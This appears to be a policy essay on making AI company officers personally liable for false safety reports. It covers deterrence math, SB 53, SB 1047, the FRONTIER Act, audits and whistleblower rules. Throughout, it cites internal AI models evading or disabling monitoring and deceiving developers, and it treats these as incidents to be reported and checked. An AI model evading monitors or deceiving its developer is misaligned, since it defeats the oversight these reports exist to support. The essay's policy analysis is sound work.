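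The threshold also rises when the officer gains more from the lie. A founder who owns a tenth of the company gains $5 million when its value rises by $50 million, so the threshold is 25% even if knowledge is always provable. The company could also share its profit from the lie by giving the officer more stock. Another $8 million in stock would raise the threshold in the original example from 10% to 50%. Such a grant might look suspicious later, but generous stock grants are not unusual at AI companies.

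Requiring repeated reports helps the enforcer because an officer who keeps lying is more likely to be caught. If each false quarterly report has an independent 5% chance of being detected, the chance that at least one of four is detected is about 19%. An officer who expected to gain $2 million over the year might risk signing one false report, but should hesitate to sign all four.

Large fines on companies can also meet the condition. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for a company with $20 billion in turnover is $600 million, which would offset a gain of $50 million if the probability of detection were just over 8%. The case for making officers liable is therefore strongest where fines on companies are small, as in California. Where fines are large, it rests on the narrower point that the executive who makes the decision may not bear the loss.

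Nobody has a good estimate of the detection probability for internal AI use. Researchers have estimated it for accounting fraud, but the first AI summaries are too recent for a comparable record. According to Brundage (2026), people outside the leading AI companies have no reliable way to check what those companies say about safety and security. Employees can talk and incidents can become public, so the probability isn't zero, but there is little reason to assume that it exceeds 10%, let alone 33%.

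### Making a confession cheaper than silence

A regulator can adjust how it treats people who tell the truth as well as the penalty for lying, though the examples so far consider only the penalty. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) is the standard analysis. It builds on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that a government can save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more heavily.

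In Kaplow and Shavell's basic model, people decide whether to commit a harmful act. The authority investigates each person with probability p, and anyone it catches pays a sanction s. Someone who cares only about the average outcome commits the act if the benefit is at least p × s. In the version with self-reporting, offenders can confess, pay a smaller sanction r, and avoid investigation. An offender will confess if r is at most p × s.

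Suppose an offender has a 10% chance of being investigated and would then face a sanction worth $20 million. Staying silent costs the offender $2 million on average. If the authority charges $1.9 million to those who confess, offenders do slightly better by confessing. Deterrence barely changes, because the offense still costs them $1.9 million.

The authority saves money because it doesn't have to investigate people who have confessed. If it investigates 10% of 100 companies, it runs 10 investigations. If 40 of those companies have broken a rule and all 40 confess, it investigates 10% of the other 60, which is six. Those who confess also exchange a small chance of a ruinous penalty for a certain, moderate one, which matters to anyone who dislikes risk.

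Some existing laws follow this logic. Kaplow and Shavell cite hit-and-run laws, which generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident. They also cite a federal environmental law under which a person can be imprisoned for failing to report a release of hazardous substances, separately from any penalty for the release.

In their model, prison is especially useful as a threat against people who stay silent, because it induces every offender to confess and nobody has to serve the sentence. This is about the best theoretical argument for attaching criminal penalties to a false report.

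When harmful acts vary in seriousness, the authority should investigate people who report nothing wrong more often than people who admit to something. A summary stating that internal use poses no serious risk would then deserve more scrutiny than one describing three evasions. Regulators may be tempted to do the reverse because the second summary is more alarming.

The model also allows for investigations that fail to find the truth. If an investigation establishes an offender's guilt only 30% of the time, the expected cost of silence in the example falls from $2 million to $600,000. Offenders will then keep quiet rather than confess and pay $1.9 million. The authority has to either investigate more often or lower the penalty for confessing, which weakens deterrence of the act itself.

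The result fails completely when the probability of detection, p, is zero. The expected sanction, p × s, is then zero however large s is, so an offender confesses only if confession carries no penalty, and a confession without a penalty does nothing to deter the harmful act. Kaplow and Shavell's argument for self-reporting assumes some chance of investigation, and the best policy in their basic model always includes one. An officer's signature raises the sanction, but by itself it may do little to raise the probability of detection.

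In the AI setting, r is whatever the developer loses by reporting truthfully, which need not be a fine. ARI would never penalize a developer for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect one that corrects its own filing errors in good faith. Both rules lower r. But under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a truthful report could also lead the government to suspend a model's internal use. If the suspension cost the developer $50 million, r would be $50 million even without a fine.

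Regulators want companies to report bad news so that they can act on it, but the more forcefully they act, the more a company gains by hiding the news. This is a difficulty for the view that liability will produce candor. Regulators can offset the incentive to hide problems by treating a company that reports one better than a company caught concealing one, but they can't promise to leave a dangerous model running.

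The model also assumes that offenders know what they have done. An executive who believes a false report sees nothing to confess, so a lower penalty for confessing will not correct the error.

### Does signing itself make people honest?

Another argument for signatures is psychological and doesn't depend on the threat of punishment. On this view, signing your name draws your attention to your own moral standards and makes you less willing to lie.

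For several years, the best-known evidence was *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012), which tested whether people lie less if they sign a form at the top, before filling it in, instead of at the bottom. In the first experiment, 101 students and university employees solved number puzzles for $1 each and reported their own scores on a mock tax form. Participants thought nobody could check their scores, but hidden codes matched each form to a worksheet. Among those who signed at the top, 37% overstated their scores, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who didn't sign.

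A second experiment with 60 people gave similar figures, 37% for signing at the top and 63% for signing at the bottom. In the third, an insurance company asked customers for their cars' odometer readings. Across 13,488 forms, customers who signed at the top reported driving about 2,400 more miles per car, or 10%, than those who signed at the bottom, although higher mileage meant higher premiums.

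Even at face value, this was poor support for officer attestation, because executives normally sign a report after someone has written it, and people who signed at the bottom cheated at least as often as people who didn't sign at all. According to BuzzFeed News, officials still tested the method on taxpayers in the United Kingdom and Guatemala, with mixed results, and a government in Canada reportedly spent thousands trying to change its tax forms.

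The finding did not replicate. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six new studies with 5,794 participants, run by a team that included all five original authors. The studies used dice rolls, word puzzles and the original number puzzles, and signing first did not reduce cheating in any of them. The sixth study directly repeated the original first experiment with 1,235 people instead of 101. It found no significant effect on the share of people who cheated, the amount they cheated by or the expenses they claimed.

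Kristal and colleagues also noticed a problem in the insurance data. Before the experiment began, cars in the group that signed at the bottom had about 15,000 more miles on their odometers than cars in the other group. Random assignment of so many customers should almost never produce a gap that large.

In 2021 Data Colada, a blog that investigates suspect research, and a group of anonymous researchers showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. In the data, customers were equally likely to have driven any distance up to 50,000 miles, and none had driven farther. People tend to round large numbers, but the new odometer readings showed no sign of rounding. Half of the earlier readings were near-copies of the other half, in a different font. Data Colada said that the data alone could not reveal who was responsible.

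The journal retracted the paper on September 13, 2021, according to a statement by one of its authors that also lists the failed replications (Mazar 2023). Two years later, the first experiment also came under suspicion. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023), Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson used hidden records in the spreadsheet to argue that someone had moved participants between groups by hand. They identified eight suspicious rows, which showed a huge effect in the predicted direction.

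The retraction leaves open whether signing makes people more honest, because Kristal and colleagues compared two positions for the signature on a form and expressly made no claim about signing versus not signing. Better evidence on that question comes from studies of honesty oaths, which people take before they have a chance to lie. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people who played an online tax game for money. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no significant benefit. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a small effect on average across another set of experiments, but in one of them the oath made people less honest.

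How people make a pledge seems to affect whether they behave honestly. In four experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Peer, Mazar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty pledges*, found that copying out a pledge by hand often reduced cheating, while reading and agreeing to one mostly didn't. Two of the researchers had also worked on the retracted paper, but the team preregistered these studies and published the data. An executive signing a certificate drafted by lawyers is much closer to reading and agreeing to a pledge than to copying one out.

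Tax authorities have reported larger gains. Peer and colleagues describe a year-long British trial in which businesses made a declaration before filling in their tax returns. The government reported that the trial raised an extra £200 million from 1.5 million customers and cost £8,000. But the declaration also reminded businesses that false information could lead to financial penalties and prosecution, so the trial can't separate the moral effect of a promise from the fear of punishment.

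The study closest to an executive's position is probably *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an experiment on lies that earned the participants money. Without an oath, 33% of the future managers told a lie that benefited only themselves, and 79% told one that also benefited another person. An oath reduced the selfish lies by 70% but the mutually beneficial ones by only 14%, which was not statistically significant. A false report on internal AI use would usually benefit both the officer who signs it and the company, so it resembles the lies that the oath did little to prevent.

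## The case that signatures prove little or make companies say less

Critics of officer attestation raise two objections. The first is that a signature nobody checks adds paperwork without changing what a company does. The second is that penalties for false statements give companies a reason to say less. A law could have both faults if it fails to deter liars but leads cautious lawyers to recommend silence.

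### Cosmetic compliance

The paperwork objection is old in corporate law. Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) examined how American law often reduces or eliminates penalties for companies that can show they had "effective" codes of conduct and compliance programs. Under the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations, a program can count as effective even if it failed to prevent the crime that brought the company to court.

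Krawiec argued that the outward signs of a good compliance program are easy to copy, while courts and regulators find it hard to tell whether the program works, especially after the fact. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore set up a program, continue the misconduct, and pay less if it is caught. It might do this because penalties are low or detection is unlikely, or because its managers enjoy the gains while shareholders bear most of the losses. Honest companies also waste money on procedures, because the law treats them harshly if they have fewer than their competitors. Krawiec accepted that most managers probably want to prevent violations, but found little evidence that these programs reduce them.

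An AI developer could easily build a program with a review committee, 30 sub-certifications and a signed summary, and it would look the same whether or not anyone read the security team's logs. Under SB 53's good-faith exception, a company accused of a false statement could offer these documents as evidence that the statement was reasonable. A court can check that forms were signed much more easily than it can judge whether a test would have caught a model disabling its monitoring.

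In a related criticism, Yockey (2012) argued that enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act encourages static compliance programs that can't deal with changing risks. This problem is probably worse in AI, where a certificate written for a model that suggests code may not cover a later model that launches its own training runs. As a remedy, Yockey wants regulators to collaborate and experiment with companies, but Krawiec warns that such arrangements let companies and their lawyers shape what the law means in practice.

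Defenders of officer attestation can reply that Krawiec was criticizing paperwork that reduces liability, whereas an officer's signature is supposed to increase it. The criticism applies fully only if the law accepts signed forms as a defense, and legislators could provide that collecting sub-certifications does not by itself make a statement reasonable. Signed reports can also be useful if someone later checks the company against them. Charnock and colleagues point out that disclosures create a record that outsiders can use to check future claims and practices.

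ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to detect violations of SB 53. The advocacy group expects the state to rely on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, and therefore to act only in fairly egregious cases. It also points out that the law sets no minimum standard for a company's framework. A developer could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant, and its chief executive could then truthfully certify that the company had followed its framework.

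Inspection can also reveal problems that an honest signer doesn't know about. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, an AI evaluation organization, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An executive who had certified those systems a month earlier could have been honestly mistaken. The threat of prison would have helped uncover the vulnerabilities only if it had led the company to invite in someone like Rein.

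### The designated scapegoat

A company can also weaken personal liability by choosing who bears it. In a 1984 book on the pharmaceutical industry, the criminologist John Braithwaite reported that some American drug companies had a "vice-president responsible for going to jail." An AI developer could make its head of safety sign the reports while other executives controlled the computing budget and the release schedule. The head of safety would answer for risks that they had little power to reduce. They could refuse to sign, or they could resign, as senior compliance officers at Twitter did in 2022, but the company might replace them with someone willing to sign.

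The usual remedy is for the law to require a senior officer to sign, as Sarbanes-Oxley does and SB 1047 would have. Top executives can hardly say they lacked the power to act, but they are further from the evidence and rely on sub-certifications from their staff, so the blame may still end up with someone junior. A law could instead require two signatures, one from the executive who controls how the company uses its models and one from the person who ran the risk assessment.

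### Indemnities and insurance

Even when the right person signs, the company may be able to pay much of the cost of a case against them. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, a company can generally reimburse an officer's legal costs, settlements and fines in a case brought by an outsider. The officer must have acted in good faith and reasonably believed that the conduct was in, or not opposed to, the company's interests. In a criminal case, the officer must also have had no reasonable cause to believe that the conduct was unlawful. The company can pay defense costs as the case proceeds if the officer promises to repay any money they turn out not to be entitled to.

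Directors' and officers' insurance can cover some costs that the company doesn't. These policies typically exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a final judgment has established it, so an officer who settles may remain covered. California doesn't allow insurance for losses caused by the insured person's own willful act. Neither insurance nor indemnity can spare an officer a prison sentence, a ban on running a company or a damaged reputation.

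Company indemnification and insurance protect careless officers much better than liars. If a law fined officers for unreasonable statements, companies and insurers might end up paying most of the fines. Personal liability would then have its full effect only on officers who knowingly lied, which is the hardest violation to prove.

Partial protection also weakens deterrence. If the company and its insurer paid $8 million of the officer's $20 million sanction in the earlier example, the detection probability needed to deter the officer would rise from 10% to about 17%.

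Legislators can prevent some of this. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, for example, prohibits companies from paying the fines that courts impose on their officers under its anti-bribery rules. An AI law could do the same and still let companies pay for legal defense. Without that help, the cost of an investigation could ruin an innocent officer, and sensible people might refuse to sign.

### The coalition letter of September 2026

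Some critics would rather not depend on companies' statements at all. On September 16, 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Republican and Democratic leaders of the U.S. Senate. Five individuals also signed, among them the New York assemblyman Alex Bores and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

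The signatories argued that AI companies had not been completely open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. They wrote that outsiders could not tell what these models can do or whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. They acknowledged that voluntary transparency had improved, but said that companies decided how far it went. They asked Congress to let the government set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to have models examined before companies deploy them internally or externally. They also wanted states to remain free to go further.

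The letter doesn't mention officer signatures or penalties for false statements. This makes sense because its complaint is mostly about what companies leave out, and a company can be less than fully transparent without saying anything false.

A company that says less may not be breaking a reporting rule. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper on misaligned AI systems, finds that nearly all of the incidents it studied appear to fall outside California's definition of a reportable incident, though it leaves the legal question in each case to others. Under both that definition and the one in the July FRONTIER Act, a model's deception of its developer counts only if it occurs outside a designed test and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The paper argues that a good reporting system would count the incidents developers contained as well as those they failed to contain.

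Companies may not know how many incidents they have had. *Deviant Machines* notes that Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents, and that the company's offline monitoring doesn't cover all internal use. An executive who certified a total after that first scan would have undercounted in good faith.

A supporter of attestation could reply that standards and audits also depend on true statements. Inspectors have to ask which models exist, who uses them and where the logs are, and false answers would misdirect them. This is a good argument for attaching false-statement liability to inspections, but anyone who makes it accepts most of the critics' point about signatures on their own.

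### How liability can discourage candor

The second objection is that even honest companies have reason to say less when they can be punished for what they say. Soon after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a commenter on the post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that the law's ban on materially false or misleading statements gives AI companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk.

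A defender of the law replied that it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and guessed that a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a statement fell outside the exemption. The commenter answered that silence was probably safer. The defender pointed out that companies can't stay entirely silent, because SB 53 requires them to publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. The commenter accepted that this might make the law beneficial overall, but noted that nothing requires an executive to discuss risk on a podcast or in a blog post.

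Penalties for lying seem to affect mandatory and voluntary statements differently. A company has to say something in a mandatory report, so a penalty should improve what it says. In an interview, it can avoid the risk by changing the subject. Voluntary statements matter because outsiders have few other sources. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that most of the information outsiders have about developers' practices comes from what the developers choose to disclose.

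Nobody in the discussion offered evidence that companies had started saying less, and SB 53's penalties are probably too small to have much effect. If a $1 million fine doesn't deter a profitable lie, it probably won't silence a company that wants to speak. The concern about silence becomes much more serious if an executive could go to prison. Legislators could reduce that risk by attaching personal liability only to required reports and leaving interviews to the ordinary law.

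Companies may hedge what they are required to certify. In an August 2024 letter opposing SB 1047, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) predicted that lawyers would tell startups to include "a litany of risks" in their certificates to avoid legal exposure. The letter cited research on financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. A certificate that lists 200 conceivable dangers would be hard to prove false, and an official reading it wouldn't learn which few worried the company's engineers.

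According to the California Assembly analysis of SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error. They also objected that companies might not know all the facts about an incident by the 15-day reporting deadline, and asked for at least 60 days to correct any violation before facing a penalty.

The law already deals with some of this, since the size of the fine depends on the severity of the violation and a company can amend its incident report when it learns more. A general 60-day grace period would also help companies that lie, because they could wait until someone caught them and then correct the report without penalty. A better rule would protect only companies that correct an error before anyone asks about it.

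### When a company has nothing to summarize

A company can also avoid making false statements about a risk by never studying it. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. If the company made no assessment, it may have nothing to summarize, and it could truthfully say that it made none.

Suppose a developer is considering a test of whether its internal model can evade monitoring. The test costs $1 million and would lead to engineering improvements worth $3 million. It has a 20% chance of producing an alarming result, and reporting one would cost the company $15 million in delays and extra scrutiny. If the company could keep the result to itself, the test would be worth a net $2 million. If it has to report truthfully, the expected cost of reporting is $3 million, and the test becomes a net loss of $1 million.

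A dishonest developer facing California's maximum fine might still run the test and conceal a bad result. The developers that skip the test are those that intend to obey the law, or whose executives could go to prison for lying. Heavier liability could therefore replace some false reports with true but less informative ones. That may be worse for safety, because a company that hides an alarming result at least knows of the problem and can fix it.

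*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, cites evidence of similar behavior in cyber insurance. It warns that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers when they want to limit liability. Companies then bury the findings of their investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and others can't learn from them. The paper finds no reason to expect AI to be different.

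SB 53's framework requirement closes part of the gap, since the state can fine a large developer that doesn't carry out the assessments it promised in its framework. But the developer decides how often it runs tests and how demanding they are. If it promises one assessment a year, it could truthfully report nothing new in three of its four quarterly summaries.

Regulators could respond by requiring the assessments as well as the summaries. They could also ask for facts that exist whether or not a company has made a formal assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, how long models typically work without human direction, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors. A company that hadn't run this last test would have to admit it. Charnock and colleagues concede that some answers could attract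 unwelcome scrutiny, but argue that companies benefit from finding problems before they become serious.

Another option is to reduce what developers lose by reporting bad news. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes participants' concern that developers might face legal or reputational consequences for disclosing a risk before they have a solution. Participants suggested safe harbors, which legally protect those who disclose, and warned that without them developers may have strong reasons to suppress the information. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends making it easy to report incidents anonymously to a government database. In the example above, if these protections cut the cost of reporting an alarming result from $15 million to $5 million, the test would again be worth running. The reputational part of that cost is harder to remove by law.

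### Could SB 1047 have sent founders to jail?

The most public argument about personal liability in AI took place in the summer of 2024, while SB 1047 still required certificates under penalty of perjury. In June, the startup incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter opposing the bill, and about 140 AI startups also signed it. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* quotes the letter's claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software."

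Other opponents made different versions of the claim:

- a16z said in the introduction to a podcast interview that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency. This is much narrower than Y Combinator's claim, and closer to what the bill said.
- *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* focused on vagueness. The bill required "appropriate" protections against misuse, and since leading researchers disagreed about what those were, the article asked how developers could swear that they had them.
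- Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* imagined a criminal adding malicious code to a harmless email written by an AI, and suggested that the developer might then face a perjury investigation. The industry group predicted that the threat would drive developers out of California.

In an open letter on July 1, Senator Scott Wiener (2024), the bill's author, called Y Combinator's claim "categorically false" because perjury requires an intentional lie. He wrote that good-faith mistakes, wrong predictions about a model and harms that a model causes are not perjury, and that the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* likewise said that the critics had misunderstood the law, since perjury means deliberate lying and is hard to prove.

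a16z replied a month later that California's test was "willfulness" rather than intent, which it took to mean a willingness to commit the act and knowledge of the facts. It was more concerned about what officers would have to swear to. They would need to describe the size of the harms that a model might cause and the risk that their safety protocol would fail. In a16z's view, an officer who left out some dire but unlikely outcome might face prosecution. The firm said that, to its knowledge, no government had ever required software developers to certify the possible risks of a product under penalty of perjury before they sold it.

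Wiener described perjury more accurately. The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CALCRIM No. 2640. Perjury (Pen. Code, § 118)* (2025), requires prosecutors to prove that the information was material, that the defendant knew it was false, and that the defendant intended to declare falsely. For a written certificate, the defendant must also have signed it and delivered it to someone, intending it to circulate as true. A defendant who actually believed the statement was true is not guilty, even if mistaken. An officer who failed to foresee a misuse would therefore not have committed perjury, and neither would the developer in the email example.

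But Wiener's account left out California's rule on unqualified statements, which is in the same instruction. Under that rule, an officer who had seen no evidence but swore that a protocol would work could have been at risk without lying in the ordinary sense.

A prosecution would have been difficult in any case. The California Penal Code limits proof by a single witness, so a lone whistleblower would have needed documents or other evidence. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) notes that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win convictions, and that the penalty more often serves to emphasize the need for honesty.

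It also reports a more plausible worry, that an ambitious prosecutor could use the clause against a company. An investigation can be expensive and frightening even without a conviction, and Wiener's definition of perjury doesn't address that concern. Another opponent, the newsletter From the New World, quoted a state Senate committee's estimate that expanding felony perjury could cost counties hundreds of thousands of dollars in incarceration. The estimate suggests the state thought some convictions were possible, but it doesn't show that honest developers would be convicted.

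Wiener removed the perjury clause that August, and Brookings says that California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government replaced it. Brookings suggests that the change might not matter much because perjury convictions are so rare. If so, opponents exaggerated the danger to founders, and the clause was unlikely to have much deterrent effect.

### Does personal liability drive good people away?

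Fear of prison could still influence people's career choices, even if it is exaggerated. An engineer deciding whether to become head of safety may not know what a perjury conviction requires. a16z wrote that the perjury clause would "undoubtedly" have a chilling effect on AI developers, but it gave no figures on people turning down or leaving jobs. SB 1047 never became law and SB 53 requires no signature, so neither provides evidence of whether a signature requirement would deter people from these jobs.

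Rough arithmetic suggests that large developers could afford to pay officers for the risk of signing. If a candidate believes that signing carries a 1% chance each year of a mistaken prosecution that would cost them $20 million, the expected cost is $200,000 a year. A cautious person would want more than that, but a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a single model can afford it. A small company might find it harder. a16z also argued that startups would have to hire expensive outside lawyers, which would favor big technology companies. Astral Codex Ten replied that the bill covered only developers rich enough to train enormous models, and that safety testing would probably add less than 1% to the cost of training.

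Pay may not solve the problem of who accepts the job. Conscientious people tend to worry more about signing something they can't verify, so they may be the first to refuse, leaving the post to someone who signs without asking questions. But a refusal can be useful if the person refuses because the company won't share its test results or give the safety team enough authority. A company that wanted to fill the post would then have a reason to do both.

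The risk also depends on what the officer has to sign. Few careful people would swear at any salary that a model poses no catastrophic risk, but many more would probably be willing to certify which tests the company ran, what the results were and which results they had personally reviewed.

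## The case for signatures backed by auditors and whistleblowers

A signature can be useful even if it proves little by itself, because it puts a claim on record that other people can check. Signing alone hardly changes the chance of detection, but an auditor who can read the company's records, or an employee willing to report what they have seen, can raise it substantially.

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues make a more general version of the argument, which they call "trust but verify." They argue that regulating early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed to serious risks. Their solution is to let companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They add that California still needs to strengthen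 its system for evaluating models. That is a considerable gap, since SB 53 gives officials no way to verify the internal-use summaries.

### From signature to evidence

Take the developer whose security team logged three cases of internal models evading monitoring. Suppose the law required its chief technology officer to sign the quarterly summary, and the officer signed one stating that no internal model evaded monitoring between July and September.

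The signature ties a named person to a specific statement about a specific period. The company can't easily say later that a junior lawyer worded it imprecisely, or that it meant only released models.

An auditor can then check the sentence against the security team's log, the alerts from the monitoring software and a list of the models in use that quarter. This is a much narrower job than deciding whether the company is safe, and a single logged evasion would contradict the summary.

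An employee may notice the mismatch first, or may know something that the auditor doesn't, such as that the team keeps a second log. If the company has signed a definite claim, the employee only has to give officials the claim and the log, instead of persuading them that the models are dangerous. But the employee must have seen the claim, and a company can keep its confidential summary from most of its staff. Legislators could require companies to show the signed text to the people whose work it describes, which would cost the companies almost nothing.

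Finally, the signed text is evidence of what the company asserted, and an audit can help prove that the officer knew it was false. If the auditor tells the officer about the three cases in November and the officer signs the same claim about them in January, the officer would struggle to claim ignorance.

Some invented numbers show how these checks add up. In the earlier example, lying stopped paying for the officer once the chance of punishment passed 10%. Suppose that news coverage and luck expose 5% of false summaries, that an auditor has an independent 20% chance of catching one, and that an employee has an independent 15% chance of reporting one. The chance that at least one of these happens is about 35%:

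1 − (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.85) ≈ 0.35

If prosecutors can prove knowledge in 30% of those cases, the officer faces a 10.6% chance of punishment, which is just enough. The chance is 7.2% with the auditor but no employee, and 5.8% with the employee but no auditor. In practice, the auditor and the employee aren't independent. An employee may find it easier to answer an auditor's question than to call a government hotline, but a company that hides a log from its staff will probably hide it from the auditor too.

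Financial auditors already use signatures in this way. Before giving an opinion on a company's accounts, they require its senior managers to sign a letter confirming, among other things, that they have handed over all the relevant records. American securities rules also forbid officers from misleading the auditor.

### Outside checks in the FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill discussed earlier, would create two outside checks.

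The first is an annual compliance audit, in which every large developer would have to hire an independent third party to check whether it had followed its own frontier AI framework. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make any payment depend on the results. The auditor would have access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needed, although the developer could require the auditor to read documents on site and restrict note-taking.

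The auditor's report would also have to assess the developer's internal controls, including how the company appointed the senior staff responsible for the framework and what authority it gave them. This could expose a company that held its head of safety accountable for risks that other executives controlled.

The second check is the licensed verification organization described earlier, which would assess the largest developers, including their internal use, at least every six months. It would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, while the annual auditor would only check whether the company followed them. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, giving the developer less opportunity to soften the findings. The bill bans results-based payments only in the annual audit and leaves verification organizations' conflicts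 of interest to later regulations.

Only these outsiders sign, and an auditor can honestly certify a report that omits an internal model the company never mentioned. The bill requires the developer to provide access but has no clause against misleading the auditor. Requiring an officer to sign a complete list of internal models and logs could partly fill this gap, because the officer would take a personal risk by leaving one out.

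One provision comes close to the sequence of signing, auditing and reporting. A verification organization must report within seven days if it determines that something the developer told the government in response to an earlier assessment is no longer accurate or is materially misleading. But that duty doesn't cover the quarterly internal-use summary, and no clause requires the auditor or the verification organization to compare the summary with the company's logs.

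The July bill also contains no whistleblower provisions. Its predecessor, the Great American AI Act, did. The *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists whistleblower protections alongside transparency and independent verification. A company's employees could still report a false summary under the July bill, since it lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but it wouldn't protect employees from being fired for doing so.

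On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, according to Targeted News Service. The updated bill keeps the verification organizations, and Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on them.

### Illinois, California and the White House deadline

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* explains that auditors must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflicts. They must also assess the developer's internal controls, much as auditors do at large public companies under section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley.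 According to Wilson Sonsini, developers must give auditors unredacted documents but can impose security and confidentiality rules. The public gets a summary and a redacted report.

The audit may not cover the statements that matter most for internal use. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with its section on frontier AI frameworks, and describes developers' duty to send catastrophic risk assessments to state officials as separate. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its framework without checking whether its risk assessments were accurate.

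*SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the California bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists independent audits starting in 2030 among the provisions that legislators removed to satisfy opponents. The bill still requires a company to describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess its risks, but it sets no minimum for that use.

The July FRONTIER Act would probably override the Illinois mandate, because it would bar states from imposing new obligations on subjects that include third-party auditing. Illinois would lose little if the federal audit replaced its own, but it would then depend on Congress to keep the federal audit strong.

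The White House has set an earlier deadline than any of these laws. The six companies whose executives signed the September accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the administration's Super Intelligence (SI) Force to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that they also agreed to form internal safety-monitoring teams and publish a timeline for technical controls by that date. By January 31, 2027, they are supposed to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

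The commitments are voluntary, and Stan points out that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. Executives have signed the accord, and it will soon have auditors, but it lacks a signed statement of what the companies have already done, which an auditor would need to compare with the records. The January standards might supply one if each company stated publicly that it met them.

### Who can report a false statement in California

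SB 53's main whistleblower protections apply only to a "covered employee", meaning one who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The security engineer who logged the three evasions would almost certainly qualify, but a researcher who saw a model disable its monitoring during an unrelated experiment might not.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things:

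- The developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.
- The developer has violated the law's disclosure rules.

The second is far easier to meet when the company has made a definite statement. An engineer may be unable to show that three evasions amount to a substantial danger, but can easily show that a summary was false if it reported no evasions.

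The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or fix the problem. It does not list outside auditors. If California later requires audits, legislators should add auditors to the list, because an audit interview is one of the most likely times for an employee to mention a second log. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who used it.

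Staff who don't qualify as covered employees have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code. It forbids retaliation against any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law. The researcher could probably rely on it to report a false summary, but not to report a danger that broke no rule.

Contractors lost their protection when legislators narrowed the bill. The loss matters because developers often use outside specialists to test their models, and those specialists may know better than anyone whether a summary matches the results. In federal securities law, by contrast, the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) that Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection extends to employees of a public company's private contractors. The majority pointed to the role of outside accountants and lawyers in the Enron scandal.

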